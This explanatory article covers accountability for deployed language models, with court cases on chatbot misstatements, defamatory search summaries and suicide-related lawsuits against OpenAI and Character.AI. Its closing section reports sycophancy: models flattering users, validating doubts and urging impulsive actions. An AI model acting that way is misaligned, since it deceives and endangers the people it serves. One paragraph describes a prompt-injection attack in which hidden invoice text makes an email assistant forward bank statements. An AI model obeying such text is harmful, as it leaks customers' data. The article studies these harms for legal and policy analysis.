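# Accountability for Deployed Language Models: Misuse, Bias, Manipulation and Unintended Behaviour

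## What accountability means and who stands behind a deployed model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to what someone types, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Banks, airlines, employers and hospitals now build these models into chatbots, search tools and software that sorts applications. Some models also work as agents, with tools to send messages, run code or publish text. Accountability for these systems concerns who must answer when one of them harms somebody, who may demand the answer, and what consequences can follow. Political scientists, philosophers and lawyers developed most of the vocabulary of accountability before these chatbots appeared, and it only partly fits the new cases.

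### An actor and a forum

Much of the research starts from a definition that Mark Bovens developed in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) to test whether European Union officials answered to anybody. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which may be a court, a regulator, a parliament or a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

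Under that last condition, a company that publishes a statement about an accident has rendered an account, in Bovens's sense, only if it could face consequences as a result. Otherwise it has only given out information. The consequence can be a fine, damages or a ruined reputation, and it need not come from the forum itself. An ombudsman, for example, often cannot punish anyone but can report to a parliament that has the power to press for change. On this view a bank's customer is a rather weak forum, because the customer can complain and leave but gains real leverage only when a court or regulator backs the complaint.

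*LAAF*, a systematic review of 122 studies (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), describes a habit of using accountability interchangeably with transparency, explainability or liability. Transparency means that information is available, whether or not anyone examines it. Explainability is how well people can work out why a model produced a given output. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or accept a penalty. Any of these can exist without accountability. For example, a developer can publish forty pages about its model without answering to anyone for what the pages describe, and a bank can settle a claim confidentially and pay in full without ever saying what went wrong.

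In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) set out four things someone must specify to apply Bovens's definition to a machine-learning system: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. The accountable actor need not be the one at fault. A society may choose an actor because it has the money to compensate people, or because only it can explain what happened.

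### One answer from a bank's chatbot

Suppose a man asks his bank's chatbot whether his mother can close her fixed-term savings account early. The chatbot replies that she can, free of charge. She closes the account, and the bank deducts €600.

The chatbot's model comes from a developer, the organisation that trains a model and releases it or sells access to it. The developer chose the training data, shaped how the model responds to instructions, and decides when a newer version replaces it. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the son's question passed through them, but the developer does not know the bank's savings terms and has no reason to.

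An integrator, in this case a software firm, turned the general model into a banking assistant. It wrote the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation), connected the model to a folder of the bank's documents and added filters. The firm cannot inspect the model's training data, but if it kept a log (a record of the system's inputs, outputs and actions), it can look up which document the assistant retrieved before replying.

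The bank is the deployer, the organisation that puts a model into a product or process that other people encounter. It supplied the documents and decided to let the chatbot answer questions about charges without staff checking the answers. It can probably read the conversation, but it will struggle to explain why the model produced that sentence. The son, as the user, chose the wording of his question and saw the reply. His mother, the affected person, saw neither the question nor the reply and has only a deduction on a statement.

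The error could have started in several places. The model may have made a plausible but unsupported statement, the folder may have held last year's terms, or the system prompt may have demanded short answers, causing the warning about charges to be left out. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), one of several works that treat such arrangements as a supply chain, warns that each actor tends to take responsibility only for the component it directly controls. Each actor also has little view of the other components. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that every organisation in the chain can add its own system prompt but none can see what the others have added, although the combination shapes the answer.

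Commercial secrecy is one reason why firms do not pass knowledge of a risk down the chain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds two that good will alone would not fix: a firm may not realise that it has created a risk, and some risks arise only when two firms' components are combined. It suggests dividing responsibility according to each actor's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. After public consultation, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration reached a similar position in *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024). The report gives reasons for holding both developers and deployers to account. Developers make the early decisions and know things that nobody else knows, while deployers matter because the context of use determines much of the actual effect and some risks cannot show up before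 release. It therefore recommends that developers pass on the intended uses and that deployers report back what happened.

This is a sensible principle of fairness, but it requires traceability, the ability to establish afterwards which model, settings, inputs and people produced an outcome. Without it, nobody can measure the contributions. In practice, the mother in the example would go to the bank, because it is the only organisation in the chain whose name she knows.

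### Four kinds of harm

Misuse is the deliberate use of a model by its own user to cause harm. For example, a fraudster might have a model write five thousand text messages in the style of a bank's security desk, each adapted to its recipient. The fraudster is clearly at fault but may be hard to identify. The messages may carry no sign of the model or account that produced them, and the account may be in a false name. If the fraudster used an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement, the developer has no record of the request.

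Bias is a systematic and unjustifiable difference in how a system treats groups of people. Suppose the bank uses a model to score loan applications, and applicants with foreign surnames score lower than neighbours with the same income and debts. Here the bank is easy to identify, but it may not have intended the difference or known about it. A refused applicant can't detect the bias from one refusal, because the pattern appears only across hundreds of applications, which are in the bank's files. Even once the pattern is found, as Cooper and colleagues observe, its source may lie in the training data or in choices somebody made later, and it is unclear whether the bank owes its explanation to the person it refused or to everyone the system put at higher risk.

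An outsider can also manipulate someone else's model through prompt injection, which means placing text in material the model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. Suppose a stranger emails a bank an invoice containing white text on a white background, which tells the bank's email assistant to forward recent statements to an outside address, and the assistant does so. The stranger is the wrongdoer but may leave only a throwaway address. A customer can find the bank and its suppliers, but they are also victims of the trick, and whether they deserve blame depends on what precautions they could reasonably have taken.

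The wrong answer about the savings account is an example of the remaining kind, unintended behaviour, which is harmful output or action that neither the developer, the deployer nor the user asked for. No one lied to the mother, so if anyone did wrong, it was someone who should have prevented the answer, perhaps the manager who approved the chatbot without testing it on questions about charges. That manager can truthfully reply that nobody foresaw this particular answer.

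### Why the usual methods of finding fault work badly

Ordinary software can also fail in ways its makers did not foresee, but a chatbot is harder to test. A tester can try the full range of numbers that an online savings calculator accepts, while a chatbot accepts any sentence in any language. The developer built the model for no particular task, and a bank that deploys it uses it for a narrow one. Cooper and colleagues attribute a good deal of harm to this mismatch. If the developer never said clearly what the model was fit for, the developer may be partly to blame.

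A language model's answers also depend on chance. The model builds its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get a correct answer one time and a false one the next. Suppose the bank's chatbot gives the false answer about charges once in every 200 times. An investigator who repeats the question 50 times has a 78 per cent chance (0.995 to the power of 50) of never seeing the fault, yet a bank that receives 10,000 such questions a year misinforms about 50 people. Failing to reproduce the answer is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot never gave it, and a customer who did not keep a copy depends on the bank's log.

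The system may also have changed by the time anyone investigates. Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026) note in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models* that developers revise the leading models without publishing schedules in advance, and that even the owners only weakly understand what each revision changed. The bank may replace its documents or rewrite its instructions in the same week. An investigator who tests today's chatbot is then testing a different system from the one that answered the son. This is one reason to keep an audit trail, a time-ordered record of technical events and who approved them that is protected against later alteration.

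### Many hands, the responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

The number of contributors was already a familiar problem in 1996, when the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described "many hands" as one of four barriers to accountability in a society that runs on computers. No single person in a software company makes all the decisions, separate groups write separate modules, programs depend on other programs, and hardware can fail. The other barriers were the habit of treating bugs as natural hazards, the temptation to blame the computer, and an industry that owned its products while disclaiming liability for them. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, update the list in their paper. They observe that calling an error inevitable was often a way to avoid responsibility in 1996, but is more plausible with machine learning, since a statistical system will make some errors however carefully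 people build it.

The problem of many hands is the difficulty of finding out who is responsible for a harm when many people contributed to it. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, and nearly 200 people died. A crew member had left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ferry was poorly designed. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, uses the disaster to show that several people can be to blame even when nobody can say how much blame each deserves.

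The responsibility gap is a different and more radical idea, that there may be no one who can fairly be held responsible. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), begins with the ordinary rule for machines. The operator is responsible for the results when a machine works as its manual specifies, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. The rule is fair because it assigns responsibility to whoever had control. Matthias then imagines a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory. Neither the manufacturer nor anyone in the building could have predicted the delay, so on Matthias's account it would be unjust to hold any of them responsible.

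A deployed chatbot fits this picture imperfectly, because most models do not retrain themselves while customers are using them. But the ordinary rule still fails for chatbots, because no manual lists the correct reply to every question, so a false answer often violates no specification.

When a complex automated system fails, people tend to find someone to blame, and it may be the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes its name from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The human nearest to the system can serve the same purpose, taking the blame for behaviour they had little control over. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers reported human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generators, and managers had ignored weeks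 of trouble with a clogged pipe. Percy and d'Avila Garcez expect a similar arrangement in therapy, with several chatbots talking to patients while one human therapist waits for an alert. The therapist would have little power over the conversations but full responsibility if one went wrong.

### Blame, payment and the law

The main reply to Matthias is that he conflates kinds of responsibility that can exist without one another. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, separates blame, the duty to compensate and punishment. He describes an engineer who deploys a self-driving vehicle whose behaviour she cannot predict, without trying to identify or reduce the risks, and it injures bystanders. The vehicle's unpredictability does not excuse her. If gaps in blame exist at all, they exist only where everyone took proper care. Even then, Königs argues, it does not follow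 that making a blameless person pay compensation would be unjust. Matthias himself mentions taxes and insurance as ways societies spread the cost of accidents that were nobody's fault.

The handbook chapter illustrates the point about control with a driver who knows that he has epilepsy, has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. He had no control at the moment of the crash, but he knew the risk when he got in. Responsibility depends on whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, and the chapter concedes that a gap in responsibility may remain where it was not. This nearly settles the bank's case, because any bank now knows that chatbots sometimes state false things fluently, even though nobody could have predicted the sentence about the savings account. Agents that improvise over many steps are a harder case, since even the kind of harm may be unexpected.

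Königs expressly sets aside the problem of many hands, so his reply does not help a victim who cannot find out who was careless. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions make accountability impossible, however hard anyone tries. From 15 papers and 27 interviews they derived 20 warning signs, and they found 17 of them in OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. In one OpenClaw incident, nobody could identify the agent's operator, meaning the person or organisation that had set it up and was running it. Their claim holds only while the arrangement stays as it is, and a workable rule tying every agent to a named operator would change it.

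The law can hold someone responsible for a harm in several ways, which require different proof. In negligence, the injured person must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less than reasonable care, and thereby caused the loss. Strict liability makes the producer of a defective product pay for the harm it causes without proof of carelessness, but such laws mostly cover injury and property damage, so the mother's €600 would probably fall outside them. A person or company can also be responsible for the acts of an agent, in the older legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf. A bank, for example, generally answers for what its clerk tells a customer at the counter, but it is unsettled how far the same reasoning applies to its software. Regulatory duties come from legislation or an authority's rules. They may oblige a company to test a system, keep records or report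 incidents, and a regulator can enforce them without waiting for a victim to sue.

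## False answers from company chatbots and search summaries: Air Canada and Google

A tribunal has already heard a claim much like the one over the mother's €600, but against an airline instead of a bank. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offers reduced fares to bereaved relatives, and its chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could still claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets both ways, applied for the refund on 17 November, and later learned from the airline's staff that it did not allow retroactive applications.

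### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The correct rule was on another page of the website, and the chatbot's reply linked to it. When Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the conversation, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link. Moffatt then took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Its decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), is now often cited as an example of a company being held responsible for its chatbot.

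Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, treated it as negligent misrepresentation. Besides the usual elements of negligence, Moffatt had to show that the airline's statement was untrue or misleading and that he had reasonably relied on it. Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers remarked that the airline was in effect calling the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. That wording is Rivers's paraphrase, though later accounts often attribute it to the airline.

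Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the website, and that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot. He found that the link did not excuse the airline, because a customer has no reason to know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between the full fares and the bereavement fares. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02.

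The decision carries little legal weight. In a message to other legal scholars, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care, but Air Canada disclosed nothing about the chatbot, so he never learned how it had been built or tested. The software may not have been a language model, since the conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The case therefore does not establish how much testing counts as reasonable care, but it does show that a company can lose by withholding evidence. Air Canada never produced the contract terms it relied on, so Rivers rejected that defence. It also offered no figure for the bereavement fare, so he accepted the one that an employee had quoted to Moffatt by telephone.

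### How Google's summary confused two publishers with other firms

Moffatt was the airline's customer and had read the false answer. A false answer can also harm the person it describes, who may have no dealings with the company and may never see the text. AI Overviews are short replies to searches, written by Google's model and shown with links to web pages. Two related publishing companies in Munich, one of which runs the online shop Verlagshaus24, objected to the overviews that appeared in January 2026 for searches combining the shop's name with the German word for "scam". Google's autocomplete suggested that word to anyone who typed the name.

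The overview of 20 January began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. Together, that text and another from 26 January accused the publishers of luring customers into subscription traps, changing names to avoid identification and charging for services based on phone calls that never happened. The model had mixed in information about other firms unconnected to the publishers. The first source the overview cited, a law firm's warning about one of those firms, did not mention the publishers.

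On 2 February the publishers' lawyers sent Google a letter demanding that it stop, and emailed a copy. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form, which they used to resubmit the complaint. A search on 10 February still produced largely similar text. On 24 February Google asked for more information. In the meantime the overview changed, and later versions included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

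### Why the protections for search results did not apply

The Munich Regional Court I issued its judgment on 28 May 2026 (LG München I, 2026, case no. 26 O 869/26). The court relied on a rule in the German Civil Code that lets people demand an end to an infringement of their rights without proving fault. Companies can use the rule to protect their business reputation. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) calls the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability very unusual.

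The theory of liability depends on whether Google infringed the publishers' rights directly or only contributed to an infringement by others. Google argued that it had at most contributed, because it merely displayed information from other people's websites. In that case, it would have had to act only after someone notified it of a violation that was obvious at first sight, and Google maintained that the publishers' complaint did not show one.

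Germany's Federal Court of Justice had set that standard for search results in 2018. It reasoned that people need search engines to make sensible use of the internet, that a general duty to check every page would threaten search engines' existence, and that a search company cannot investigate what a page says because it has no contact with the people who wrote it. The Munich court found that these reasons did not apply to the overview, which was a new text in Google's own words and structure and contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. Google could compare such a text with its sources without contacting anybody, and people can use a search engine well without the overview.

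A 2013 ruling on autocomplete was closer to this case, because the Federal Court of Justice had accepted that the suggested words were Google's own content. But it had held Google responsible only once the company knew of a possible violation. The Munich court considered that an overview goes well beyond a suggestion, since it answers a question that autocomplete only proposes. It also reasoned that the publishers could not sue the owners of the linked websites, who had never made the false claims, so if Google had to act only on obvious violations, as it argued, nobody would be liable for the rest. For similar reasons, the court refused Google the protection that the EU's Digital Services Act gives to companies that store other people's content.

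The court added that even if Google only had to check an overview after a complaint, it had received one and still had not compared the overview with its sources. The law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) suggests that this duty may matter more to search companies than the ruling on whose words the overviews are, because the court did not limit the duty to obvious violations. A company would then need staff or software that can judge whether the source pages support a disputed sentence.

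Google also argued that users could check the links themselves and generally know not to trust AI-generated information blindly. The court accepted that this might be true but held that a speaker can be liable for a false statement even if further research would expose it. German courts already apply that rule to newspaper front pages, which many people read without opening the paper. The overview's statement was self-contained and gave no hint that it might be unreliable. The court also observed that if everyone had to check every link, the overview would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it. Rivers had likewise declined to require Air Canada's customers to compare its web pages.

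### The order and the appeal

Google tried to defend the overview by submitting bad reviews that customers had posted online. The court held that reviews by unknown users do not prove their allegations, and that Google bore the burden of proving factual claims this damaging. It gave Google's freedom of expression less weight than a human critic's because an algorithm had generated the opinions and they mainly reflected Google's business activity.

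The order forbids Google from repeating a list of specific statements. Each breach can bring a fine of up to €250,000, or detention of up to six months for members of its management. The publishers lost on two points. The first was an alleged partnership with a debt-collection company. The court did not think this allegation damaging enough to shift the burden of proof, and the publishers had not shown it to be false. The second was a statement that did not appear in either overview. Google must pay 80 per cent of the court costs and each publisher 10 per cent. The publishers did not ask for damages in these proceedings.

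This is an interim injunction, for which the parties need only make their facts credible, for example by a sworn statement, rather than prove them fully. It took effect at once, and Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry *Lawsuit concerning false AI-generated statements in AI Overviews* lists it as in force. Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (12 June 2026) reports that Google announced an appeal, so a higher court may reject the first-instance court's reasoning.

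Another German court, a regional court in Berlin, has taken a different view of the technology. Grünecker reports that on 1 June 2026 it rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI-generated search results. It held that users understand such summaries as drawn from third-party websites, and that the search company merely provides the technical framework. The two decisions apply different areas of law, so they do not strictly conflict, but their accounts of how readers understand search summaries are hard to reconcile.

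### Why OpenAI won in Georgia

The leading American decision favoured the developer. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. The reply falsely stated that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters sued OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes his case as apparently the first lawsuit over defamatory output from a chatbot. On 19 May 2025 a Georgia judge, Tracie Cason, ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

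She gave three independent reasons. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the reply as a statement of fact, because Riehl had seen repeated warnings about mistakes, knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, and was using a version whose training data ended before the lawsuit began. Within 90 minutes he had established that the accusation was false. Second, Walters failed to prove fault. Third, Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damage.

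The reasoning on fault applies most widely. Walters argued that OpenAI was careless to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would sometimes invent facts. Cason answered that this would amount to strict liability, because a developer would be liable for its language model's mistakes no matter how much care it took. Walters had no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, which he needed to prove carelessness. As a public figure, he also had to show "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in its efforts to reduce errors, and Walters did not challenge this.

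In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, his commentary on the ruling, law professor Eric Goldman considers the lawsuit too weak for others to learn much from it. He sees a problem with measuring care by industry practice, because OpenAI is large enough to set the practice and will probably always meet it, while smaller companies may not. He also points out that if warnings alone defeat a claim, there will be no more such claims.

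### Warnings, belief and fault

The outcomes in Munich and Georgia differed partly because the claimants wanted different things. The publishers asked the court to make Google stop, and German law allows such an order without proof of fault. If they had asked for compensation, they would normally have had to prove intent or negligence, as Walters had to. Headlines about Google's liability for false summaries therefore overstate the judgment. A company that lost sales in January because of a false overview has an order against repetition but no compensation.

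The courts also differed on whose reading of the text mattered. In Georgia, one well-informed journalist's disbelief helped to defeat the claim. The Munich court read the text as an average reader would, and did not require anyone to testify that they had believed it. That approach seems better suited to search, where readers are numerous and anonymous and most have no special knowledge of the subject. It would not necessarily have saved Walters's claim, because the false accusation against him reached only one person, who soon realised it was false. Tedone (2026), in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, expects that such a claim would struggle in England too, where a statement must cause or be likely to cause serious harm to someone's reputation.

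The Georgia court gave warnings great weight and the Munich court gave them almost none, but the facts differed. Riehl had seen repeated warnings, while the Munich court found nothing in the overview itself to indicate that it was unreliable. Tedone doubts that warnings will keep their force as people come to trust AI systems more and check them less. Warnings are also weaker when the harm is to a reputation, because the person harmed is not the reader who sees the warning and so has no chance to heed it.

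American law may still move away from the Georgia ruling. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google over 22 outputs from August to October 2025 that falsely described him as, among other things, a convicted criminal and a participant in the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021. On 24 July 2026 the Delaware Superior Court, in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), refused to dismiss the claim. Judge Meghan Adams noted that Delaware does not require proof that a recipient believed the statement. She said Walters's case was different because the Georgia judge had ruled after the parties exchanged evidence, and she declined to weigh Google's warnings until it was clear which users had seen which warning.

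At this stage a claim needs only to be possible. Starbuck relied partly on a figure of 2,843,917 users, supplied by Google's chatbot, to show that other people had received the falsehoods. Adams accepted the figure for now, although a chatbot that invents criminal convictions can also invent a statistic. Moffatt had a screenshot and the publishers had saved copies of the overviews, but probably only Google's own logs can show how many people saw the falsehoods about Starbuck.

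Complaints may also be useful as evidence. Starbuck alleges that Google's legal department received two letters from him before the first of the 22 outputs appeared. If the letters identified the same falsehoods and reached the people responsible, they could help show actual malice. Walters never asked for a retraction, so he had no similar evidence.

### Treating the chatbot as the company's agent

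Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, argue for a simpler rule in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026). They think the law should treat an AI system as the agent of whoever deploys it. A company would be liable for errors in its summaries if it hired people to write them, and it would be bound by a contract that a human representative signed in its name. Excusing the company when software does the same work would reward it for replacing people, since it would avoid responsibility for mistakes as well as saving money. According to the podcast Margin of Thought, California has moved to block the defence that "the agent did it".

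This principle is persuasive as a point about incentives, but it leaves a problem as legal doctrine. An employer is usually liable for a clerk's wrongful act, such as failing to take the care a person should, and software cannot fail in that way. A court could ask whether the answer would have been careless from a human clerk, as inventing a refund rule plainly would be, or it could make the company pay for every false answer. The second option is close to the strict liability that Cason rejected and that families have invoked in lawsuits over deaths after chatbot conversations. Neither Rivers nor the Munich judges had to choose, because they treated the words as the company's own rather than an agent's.

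The most serious objection to holding companies liable for false summaries is that useful services could suffer. Schneier and Sanders cite tests in which about 10 per cent of AI Overviews contained mistakes, and calculate from more than five trillion searches a year that Google produces 16,000 erroneous summaries every second. That figure is too high because not every search yields a summary, but the true number must still be very large. No company can check that many texts by hand. Grünecker warns that a company liable for each false summary would restrict its system too much. It might stop summarising anything about businesses and fraud, and people who search for a real swindler's name would then not see an accurate warning.

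Schneier and Sanders accept that some services, such as AI lawyers and doctors, may become unprofitable, and say that the law has no duty to accommodate untrustworthy systems. If a system helps far more people than it harms, their argument gives too little weight to what the people it helps would lose. But this objection needs evidence, and Google offered none at the Munich hearing when it asserted that liability would make AI in search impossible. Search users would also still have the ordinary links without AI summaries.

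A duty to check after a complaint would require much less work than a duty to get everything right the first time. Google would have had to compare one disputed paragraph with a handful of web pages. But the first victims would receive no compensation, and people would have to find out for themselves what a company's system is showing strangers about them.

It may also be unclear which company behind a system is the deployer. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) lists the cloud provider among those that may share responsibility. The rule is easiest to apply when a bank or an airline is speaking to its own customers, and hardest when an agent publishes on its own and nobody can find the person who set it up.

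### Whether the deployer can pass the cost to the developer

Google and OpenAI had each built the model they offered to the public, so they had no supplier to blame. An airline or bank more often buys access to another company's model. If a customer wins a claim against it, the airline or bank may want to recover the money from the developer. Its chances depend largely on its contract with the developer. A warranty is a promise about what the product will do. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other side's losses, typically when an outsider sues. A liability cap limits what either side can recover from the other.

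The standard commercial terms that OpenAI and Anthropic offered in 2025 gave customers little recourse against either company when a model they had deployed gave a false answer. Neither company warranted that answers would be accurate, and both made the customer responsible for judging whether an answer was suitable for its intended use. Both offered an indemnity against claims that the service infringed intellectual property, such as a lawsuit over copied text, but this didn't cover a lawsuit over an invented refund rule. With some exceptions, both capped liability at roughly what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months.

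If an airline pays a chatbot developer C$50,000 a year, and a false refund rule leads 1,000 passengers to win the same damages as Moffatt, the airline owes C$650,880. With the developer's liability capped at one year's fees, the airline could recover at most C$50,000. It would first have to prove that the developer broke the contract, which is difficult when the contract never promised accuracy.

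Anthropic's terms also required business customers to tell their own users to check factual statements independently. Such a notice helps protect the developer from claims by the airline, but it may do much less to protect the airline from claims by passengers if other tribunals share Rivers's view that customers need not double-check what a company tells them. That would leave the deployer with most of the risk. This is partly reasonable, because the airline knows its own refund rules and can test the chatbot on them, while the developer cannot. But the airline cannot do much about a model's general tendency to make things up, and under the cap, the developer has little financial reason to reduce it beyond the fear of losing customers.

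A large buyer may negotiate better terms, and a deployer that hired an integrator may have stronger promises from that firm. A company that uses an open-weight model may have no paid supplier to claim against. None of these contracts binds an outsider. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* gives the example of an AI sales agent that defames a rival business while trying to win over a customer. The rival has signed none of these contracts, so it can sue whichever company the law of defamation allows, and the deployer and developer must then settle between themselves who pays.

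## Deaths after conversations with ChatGPT and Character.AI

When a chatbot's false answer causes financial loss or damages someone's reputation, the claimant usually has to prove carelessness to get compensation. After a death or injury, claimants can also sue under strict product liability, which does not require that proof. Since 2024, dozens of families and injured users have brought such claims against OpenAI and Character Technologies, the company behind the Character.AI app. None of the lawsuits described here had reached a verdict by early December 2026, so the claimants' accounts of the conversations remain allegations.

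### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, talked for months to one based on a *Game of Thrones* character, and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in federal court that October. She alleged that the app had made him dependent on it, that characters had held sexual conversations with him, and that the last replies he received encouraged him to die.

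The companies asked the court to dismiss the case, but on 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims continue. Her ruling did not decide why Sewell died, because at that stage, as in Starbuck's lawsuit, a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true.

Character Technologies argued that product liability did not apply to its app because the app was a service. Conway held that the app was a product for claims about defects in its design, such as the lack of an age check, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes her reasoning that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

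The company also argued that the First Amendment, which protects speech in the US, gave its users a right to receive what the chatbot wrote. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but the Free Speech Center reported that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", which left her free to reconsider once there was evidence.

Although Google did not run the app, Garcia alleged that the underlying model began at Google and that Google helped build it into Character.AI. Conway allowed her to argue that Google was therefore the manufacturer of a defective component. Goldman worries in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that this could make any developer strictly liable for whatever another firm builds on its model.

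He also thinks an app's design can't be separated from its content, because nobody can describe the defect without describing what the app displays. This objection is persuasive when the alleged defect is a character's seductive manner, but weaker when it is a missing age check, which doesn't depend on what the character says. Goldman replies that the First Amendment forbids the government to require age checks online, but a month after Conway's ruling the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring them on pornography sites.

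No higher court has resolved the dispute. Conway refused to let the companies appeal immediately, and on 7 January 2026 they agreed to settle. She dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the lawsuit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). ABC 17 News reported that the founders and Google joined the settlement and that the defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not disclosed. The families may have received money, but the public never got an explanation of the app's design that had been tested in court, and other judges do not have to follow Conway's reasoning.

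### Raine and the San Francisco cases

Adam Raine, a Californian, began using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged 16. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI on 26 August. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes the lawsuit as the first of its kind against the company. They allege that ChatGPT isolated their son from his family, affirmed his suicidal thoughts and gave him information about methods. They later also alleged that OpenAI had loosened its rules for conversations about suicide in the year before he died.

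More lawsuits followed in November. The plaintiffs' lawyers asked for a single judge to manage eight cases. Five of these concerned the deaths of people aged between 16 and 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI supported the request and Matthew Raine opposed it. Judge Stephen Murphy granted it in the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated 3 February. By then there were twelve cases, and he paused them all until a coordinating judge took over. Coordination spares the parties from arguing the same points in several courts, but it delayed the case of the Raines, who had sued first.

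Judge Ethan Schulman, who now has the cases, appointed lead lawyers for the plaintiffs in August. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) names Microsoft as a defendant alongside OpenAI. By 1 December there were 33 coordinated lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

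Mathias Habib died in April 2026, aged 15. His father alleges that ChatGPT drew Mathias, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. Two people who survived, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege in lawsuits that months of manipulation by ChatGPT left them with psychosis. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced these lawsuits and represents all three claimants.

### How a model learns to agree too much

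The plaintiffs complain about several features of ChatGPT, including its memory for intimate details, its human-like manner and its constant availability. They most often allege sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user even when the user is wrong or in danger.

Sycophancy can arise from ordinary training without anyone intending it. After a model has learned to produce text, developers collect people's judgements about which of its answers are better. They train a second model to predict those judgements, then adjust the first so that its answers get higher predicted scores. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, agreement raises the score. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

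OpenAI has described one such failure itself. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and three days later it began to withdraw it. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), the company wrote that, as well as flattering people, the update had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The changes included a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

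OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. Automated evaluations and a trial with a small number of users both gave good results. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because users in the trial seemed to like the update. None of the tests that could block a release was specifically for sycophancy.

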